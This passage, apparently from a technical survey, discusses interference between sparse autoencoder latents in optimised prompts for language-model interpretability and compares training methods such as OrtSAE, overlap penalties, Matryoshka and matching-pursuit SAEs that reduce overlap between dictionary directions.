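The first column favours PRISM, because it gets five attempts and the other methods get one. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about as high as GPT-Explain's real descriptions. PRISM's 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, and it is still clearly higher. For SAE latents, PRISM does no better than a single description, perhaps because most latents have only one main subject. Consistent with this, its five descriptions were most alike for the Gemma Scope latents.

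Applying the same clustering to optimised prompts from many runs would help if some prompts were about magnets and others about superheroes. However, interference mixes subjects within a single prompt, and clustering would not separate them if every prompt mentioned both.

### Editing the prompt

Replacing tokens one at a time can separate the subjects within a single text. Thompson and colleagues used gradients to choose 32 substitutes for each token in a 12-token prompt, giving 384 variants. For each position, they recorded how far the activation fell with the worst substitute and with the best one. If even the best substitute lowers the activation sharply, that exact token matters. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended more on earlier ones.

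This differs from looking at how active a latent is at each token, which is how Graham and colleagues decide which tokens EPO-Inpainting should keep. A magnets latent may be active at "magnet" partly because of an earlier word, and only changing that word would reveal its effect.

Substitutes chosen by gradient are not ideal for detecting interference, because the gradient favours tokens that should keep the score high. It may replace "Avengers" with another superhero word that has the same effect. A researcher who suspects interference from a superhero feature should choose neutral substitutes by hand. Replacing tokens in pairs can also help, since the score may stay high when either of two words is replaced only because the other is still there. A 12-token prompt has 66 pairs to test.

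If removing a superhero word lowers the activation, the edit may have removed either interference or context that made "magnet" easier to understand. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in only one respect, if they vary both subjects. In the table's invented example, magnets have a strength of 5, and superheroes add 3 to the readout of a text that mentions both.

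| Subjects in the text | Readout if superheroes interfere | Readout if superheroes provide context |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Superheroes only | 3 | 0 |
| Magnets only | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Interference adds the same amount whether or not magnets are present, whereas context helps only when there is a magnet to clarify. Testing text that mentions superheroes but not magnets therefore distinguishes interference from context, though the original prompt may not contain such text.

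The researcher has to use the value before the threshold, because with a JumpReLU threshold of 4 both columns become 0, 0, 5 and 8, and the difference disappears. Real models are not perfectly additive, so it would be wise to repeat the test with several wordings and check that the change in readout matches the change in the superhero latent times its overlap with the target.

A researcher can then use dataset passages at several activation levels to check whether the suspected subject matters in ordinary text. For the magnets latent, they could sample passages with activations near the maximum, at about half the maximum and just above the threshold, and count how many mention superheroes but not magnets. Weak interference is a likely explanation if such passages appear only near the threshold, but if they also appear near the maximum, superheroes probably belong in the latent's description.

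### A procedure for the "Stark magnet" prompt

The prompt that ADAPT found for the Marvel and magnets latents reads "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". ADAPT scored both latents at the prompt's last token, "the". The steps below show how a researcher could test whether the Marvel latent contributes to the magnets latent's activation. Cardoso and colleagues did not run these tests, so the outcomes are unknown. The model and both latents are public.

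1. Run the prompt through Gemma 2 2B and list every active latent at "the", "magnet" and "Stark". Record the magnets latent's pre-activation at "the", and calculate how much each other latent and the reconstruction error contribute to it. For the Marvel latent, this is its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the magnets latent's encoder direction.

2. Repeat the analysis with sparse inference on the same dictionary. If the magnets latent switches off and the Marvel latent stays on, the original activation may be spurious. If the magnets latent stays on, an imitation by several other latents remains possible.

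3. Make three more versions of the prompt by replacing "Stark" with an unrelated surname, "magnet" with an unrelated noun, and then both. Compare the magnets latent's pre-activation at "the" in all four versions. If "Stark" raises it by a similar amount with and without "magnet", and the rise matches the contribution calculated in the first step, the Marvel latent interferes. If "Stark" raises it only alongside "magnet", context is more likely. "Stark" is also an ordinary adjective, so the test needs other Marvel names too.

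4. Replace the remaining tokens one at a time. "Times" and "aanki" may be leftovers that barely affect either latent.

5. Search for the magnets latent alone from several starting points, with and without a penalty on the Marvel latent. The original search rewarded both subjects, so "Stark" would be there even if the two directions were perpendicular. If the new prompts reach high activations without Marvel, the magnets latent does not need it.

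6. Look at ordinary passages about Marvel, leaving out any that involve magnets. Magneto makes this harder than it sounds. If the remaining passages still activate the magnets latent strongly, its label should mention Marvel, even if the cause is an accident of geometry.

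## Training dictionaries whose directions overlap less

The methods so far use a fixed dictionary and try to work out what the target's neighbours contributed. Researchers have also tried to train SAEs whose directions overlap less, which might leave less interference for a search to exploit.

### Why sparsity leaves directions overlapping

Latents are already better targets than neurons because they more often stand for one subject. But the usual training objective has no term for the angles between latents' directions, and overlapping directions can help an SAE reconstruct vectors accurately with few active latents.

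Suppose "starts with E" and "elephant" are perpendicular features, both active at strength 1 on the word "elephant". An SAE with a latent for each feature needs both latents to reconstruct the vector. If its elephant latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, that latent alone reconstructs the vector exactly, and the "starts with E" latent stays off. Researchers call this absorption. The elephant latent now has an overlap of 0.71 with the "starts with E" latent, so any word that begins with E could raise the score in a search along the elephant latent's decoder direction.

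Independent features can merge for the same reason. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single latent for "red square", which overlaps with both "red" and "square". *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* had already argued that a sparsity penalty may favour common combinations over the individual features.

Larger dictionaries also split broad latents into narrower ones. A magnets latent might split into one for fridge magnets and one for electromagnets. If each new direction mixes the magnets direction equally with a separate perpendicular one, the two overlap by 0.5. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger SAEs learn both new latents and near-copies of those in smaller SAEs. Adding the new latents to a smaller SAE improved its reconstructions, while adding the near-copies made them worse.

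### A penalty on every pair

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf's 2026 work, whose coherence measure appeared earlier, adds a penalty on overlap to the training objective:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} + \lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2.$$

The first term is the relative reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of decoder directions, so it is proportional to the mean squared overlap $\mu$ when the directions have unit length. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages overlap.

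A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, too many to check at every step, so Miller and colleagues apply the penalty to 1,024 random latents at a time. Any given pair is sampled together about once every 4,096 steps. With the batch size they report, one pass over their training data takes roughly 23,000 steps, so the penalty would apply to a particular pair of close neighbours only five or six times. It should therefore reduce overlap across the dictionary as a whole more reliably than it separates individual near-duplicates.

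They justify the penalty with a bound on the side effects of an intervention. Let $z$ list the strengths of all $d$ features, so that the activation vector is $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. Reading each feature with a plain dot product gives $D^\top D z$ instead of $z$, and the difference is interference. Now raise one feature's strength by $\delta$, and compare the output the model would produce without interference to the output it actually produces. If $K$ features are active at random, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference, averaged over all features, is at most

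$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A\rVert^2\,(d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2+\delta^2).$$

Here $A$ is the matrix that turns feature strengths into scores for the possible outputs, and $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The quantity $(d-1)\mu$ is the sum of a direction's squared overlaps with the rest of the dictionary, averaged over all directions. It also matters for visualisation, because the earlier formula for the best mixture depends on the same sum. A lower $\mu$ therefore limits both the side effects of an intervention and the average gain a search could get from neighbours if it could set feature strengths freely. Neither can fall to zero, since $(d-1)\mu$ is at least 27.4 for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

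This minimum makes the bound very loose. The squared difference between two lists of probabilities never exceeds 2. With $\delta = 200$, about the size of the interventions in the experiments, the bound falls below 2 only if $\lVert A\rVert$ is less than about 0.002. The formula explains why lower coherence should help, but the size of the benefit has to be measured experimentally.

### Swapping names in an adapted model

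Miller and colleagues retrained an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B with $\lambda$ set to 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$, allowing 20 active latents per token. They then inserted each SAE after layer 13, so that everything passing that layer had to go through the 20 active latents. They froze the SAE's decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it. The retraining and the fine-tuning both used a collection of mathematics problems.

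*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) introduced this kind of fine-tuning to reduce how much an SAE's reconstruction errors harm a model's predictions. In the later experiment, it also lets the model adjust to a dictionary with less overlap. The results therefore describe the fine-tuned model and don't show that the original Gemma 2 2B stores its features along these directions.

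The penalty reduced overlap without significantly changing accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems. To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 problems about men or boys. Whenever the latent for the original name was active, they switched it off and inserted another name's latent at strength 200. Trying every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. They also ran a smaller test with five animals.

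| Result after the swap | No penalty | Strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer includes the new name | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Share of the original wording kept, names | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Change in which latents are active, names | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Answer includes the new animal | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Correct solution, animals | 62.8% | 72.5% |

For names, 60.1% to 65.8% of the solutions were correct across all penalties and insertion strengths. The clearest gain is in how often the new name appeared, so the intervention achieved its purpose more often. The second and third rows measure side effects more directly. They improved by only 1% and 4%, and both were worse with the two milder penalties than with no penalty. The case for more isolated interventions is therefore weaker than the rise from 62.2% to 74.9% suggests.

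Interpretability did not improve either. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a description of each latent, then tried to pick the matching text from five. It succeeded 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the differences between penalties were not significant. The strictest penalty also left only about two thirds as many latents in use. A subject whose latent no longer activates is unavailable as a target and would be missing from a list of active neighbours.

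A latent's description can be misleading. One latent's description mentioned fish, and the texts that most activated it were about aquariums. When Miller and colleagues inserted it in place of "Mike", the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem. The latent seems to represent "aqua" more broadly than its top texts suggest.

They repeated the name test on Llama 3.2 1B, with 14,336 latents after layer 12 of 16. Stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest also removed the old name more reliably. Accuracy looked lower under stricter penalties, but the difference was not significant with only 180 examples.

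### Penalising only the closest neighbour

Korznikov and colleagues penalise each latent's largest overlap instead of adding up all of them. At every training step, OrtSAE divides the latents at random into equal groups, finds each latent's closest neighbour within its group, squares their overlap and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\; d_i\cdot d_j\Big)^2, \qquad j \text{ in the same group as } i.$$

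With 65,536 latents in eight groups, two close neighbours fall in the same group about once every eight steps. The formula also keeps the sign of the overlap, so it has no effect on strongly negative overlaps unless a latent has no positive neighbours. This suits visualisation, where positive overlaps cause most of the problems.

The table compares four kinds of SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and about 70 active per token. BatchTopK keeps the highest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. Each one, even the smallest, must learn to reconstruct the vectors by itself, which pushes general concepts into the first latents.

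| SAE | Average closest overlap | Variance explained | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 78.4% | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 84.3% | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 81.1% | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 83.6% | 0.340 | 0.095 |

If a typical latent's closest neighbour is active at strength 10, it adds about 3.5 to that latent's readout with BatchTopK and 1.1 with OrtSAE. OrtSAE reconstructs activations only slightly less accurately. On layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, switching from BatchTopK to OrtSAE also reduced the average overlap between a latent and its closest neighbour from 0.327 to 0.107, and the absorption rate from 0.148 to 0.070.

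The composition rate is weaker evidence than the absorption rate. It measures how well a second, smaller SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from shared parts. Nearly perpendicular directions are hard to rebuild this way whether or not each represents a single concept, so a penalty on overlap would probably lower the rate either way. The absorption rate depends instead on which latents respond to which words.

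Matryoshka SAEs have slightly more overlap than OrtSAE but much less absorption, even though their training doesn't penalise small angles between directions. They also did best when the researchers switched off latents to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender in a test of guessing professions. They scored 0.385 on Gemma, against 0.322 for OrtSAE and 0.308 for BatchTopK. Both how far apart a dictionary's directions are and how it divides up broad and narrow concepts seem to matter.

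OrtSAE can also separate features that a BatchTopK latent combines. One BatchTopK latent was active only on "Queen", but its direction was close to the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. A search for text that scores highly along the BatchTopK direction could have raised its score by using other titles, even though the latent was not active on them in ordinary text.

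### How much overlap still allows imitation

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) repeats a common argument for keeping directions nearly perpendicular. There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into parts, so training may not settle on the true ones. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem that shows how little overlap a guarantee requires. If the largest overlap in a dictionary, ignoring sign, is $\mu_{\max}$, a vector has at most one description using $K$ or fewer latents as long as

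$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu_{\max}}\right).$$

In the three-vector example, $\mu_{\max}$ is 0.5, so the guarantee covers only descriptions that use a single latent. It doesn't rule out superheroes and tax law combining to look like magnets.

With 20 active latents, as in the experiment on Gemma, the guarantee requires that no two directions overlap by more than 0.026. The Welch bound for that dictionary, 0.0205, doesn't rule this out, but directions in trained dictionaries overlap far more. OrtSAE's average closest overlap is 0.112, so the guarantee can cover at most four active latents, and the SAE uses about 70. Imitation may still be rare, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, but OrtSAE's reduction in overlap isn't enough to exclude it.

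### Subtracting each direction before choosing the next

Matching pursuit changes how an SAE selects latents but doesn't penalise their overlap. It selects the latent with the highest readout, subtracts that latent's contribution from the vector, and repeats this on what remains. For superheroes at strength 2, it selects the superhero latent, and the subtraction leaves nothing, so the magnets latent correctly stays off.

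Overlap can still cause mistakes when several features are active. With magnets at strength 1 and superheroes at strength 2, the superhero readout is 2.5. Subtracting all of it also removes part of the magnets feature. Magnets and tax law then tie for second place at 0.75, even though tax law is absent.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, trained matching-pursuit SAEs on four image models. They measured coherence with the Babel function, which is the largest total overlap, ignoring signs, between one direction and any $r$ others. By this measure, the directions in the matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than those in standard SAEs, but the directions selected for the same input overlapped less. Overlap between directions selected together matters more for interference on ordinary inputs.

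Another test of the method used 20 artificial concepts, some of which were subtypes of others. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed general concepts into specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept general and specific concepts separate, but gave subtypes of the same concept negative overlaps that the true directions did not have. Matching pursuit recovered the whole arrangement when the subtypes overlapped only slightly or moderately, but did worse when they overlapped strongly.

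This advantage did not hold up in a larger test. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, where each feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averaged about 0.15. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because researchers expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors best but was poor at recovering the true features. When they used fewer dimensions, which increased the overlap, it reconstructed the vectors better but recovered the features less well.

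Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits overlap between directions. At each step it can pick any direction that happens to fit what remains to be reconstructed, and in a crowded space many directions do. Optimised prompts can exploit overlap in the same way. The pattern also appears in language models. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and they reconstructed well but scored poorly on a standard set of interpretability tests.

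Matryoshka SAEs recovered the artificial features best. Their latents, used as detectors, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no missed features and no false alarms. Linear classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.97, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. One reason is that a dictionary with too few latents gains by merging features that often occur together. A dictionary with perpendicular directions can therefore still contain latents that mix subjects.

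### Separating the dictionary does not separate the model's features

OrtSAE leaves the language model unchanged, so the activation vectors still contain the model's own feature directions, and these can interfere even when the SAE's latents are perpendicular. Suppose the true magnets and motor directions overlap by 0.3, and a penalty makes the SAE use two perpendicular directions instead, by rotating both away from each other by the same angle. The magnets latent's direction then still overlaps with the true motor direction by 0.15. A motor feature at strength 10 therefore adds 1.5 to the magnets readout, compared with 3 if the latent matched the true magnets direction, even though the two latents have zero overlap.

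Fine-tuning the model, as Miller and colleagues do, may align its features with the dictionary. But any prompt optimised in that model would show what the adapted model represents, rather than the original. They fine-tuned theirs on mathematics and forced it to pass all its information through 20 latents.

Some overlap is meaningful, so forcing directions apart can also hide relationships that the model uses. For example, it can hide whether the model treats motors as evidence for magnets.

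A different readout can reduce the measured overlap without retraining. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAE directions for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models are nearly perpendicular under a modified dot product, $d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_j$, which gives less weight to dimensions that many directions share. Much of this follows from the formula, because any dictionary whose directions all have the same length under the modified product has the minimum summed squared overlap. The paper also finds that the encoders learn approximately this readout, so a search that maximises a latent's activation may already avoid some of the overlap between decoder directions.

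### Are the latents the model's own features?

Reducing overlap between latents helps less if the latents don't correspond to what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs from separate training runs. Some latents had no close counterpart in the other SAE, though many of these were still interpretable. A neighbour that seems to interfere in one dictionary may therefore not exist in another. However, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that increasingly large SAEs for two text-embedding models recovered a growing set of stable features, as expected if at least some latents match real features.

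A latent can also point in the right direction without detecting the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that represented 22 features well in eight dimensions. In the better SAE, every feature had a matching latent, meaning one whose direction overlapped with the feature's by at least 0.90, ignoring sign. But two of these 22 latents were never active when their feature was present alone. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features had a match, and three of the matching latents were inactive under the same condition. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE and includes many matches below 0.90.

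The two silent matches in the better SAE arose because the toy model stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the SAE used one latent for each pair. The latent responded to one feature and stayed off for the other. If a researcher ignored the sign and labelled the latent with the wrong member of the pair, an optimised input would show the opposite feature. A penalty on squared overlap could encourage such sharing, because giving each feature its own latent creates an overlap of −1, which incurs the maximum penalty. OrtSAE's penalty would not encourage it, since it is based on the most positive overlap.

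Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from texts with and without that concept. Only seven concepts had a latent whose direction overlapped theirs by at least 0.5, and one of those latents was never active on texts about its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common such silent latents are. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might respond to all of them, or the estimated directions might share something unrelated to the concepts.

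Experimenters also tested whether language models respond differently to SAE directions than to random ones. They rotated activation vectors in early layers of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B and measured the change near the end of each model. Directions built from contrasting texts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences, had a large effect after a small rotation. SAE directions needed much larger rotations and mostly behaved like random ones. This suggests that the models don't use these latents as basic units. The evidence is mixed, though, because SAE latents fell between contrasting-text directions and random ones in the test of mixtures described earlier.

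### Would optimised prompts become purer?

Miller and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no experiments with optimised prompts, so their results do not show whether a prompt optimised for a latent in one of these dictionaries would contain fewer unrelated subjects.

The answer probably depends on which score the search maximises. In a dictionary like OrtSAE's, other latents should contribute less to a search along a decoder direction. They might not contribute less to a search that maximises a latent's activation, because neither OrtSAE's penalty nor the one on all pairs constrains the encoder directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a penalty better suited to such a search. It pushes the encoder direction of each of the SAE's most general latents to be perpendicular to the decoder directions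 of the others. The penalty also kept more latents in use, whereas the strictest penalty on Gemma left about a third of them unused.

With matching pursuit, superheroes alone could no longer activate the magnets latent, although superheroes and tax law together still could. Until matching pursuit selected that latent, the score would stay at zero, so the search would have nothing to guide it.
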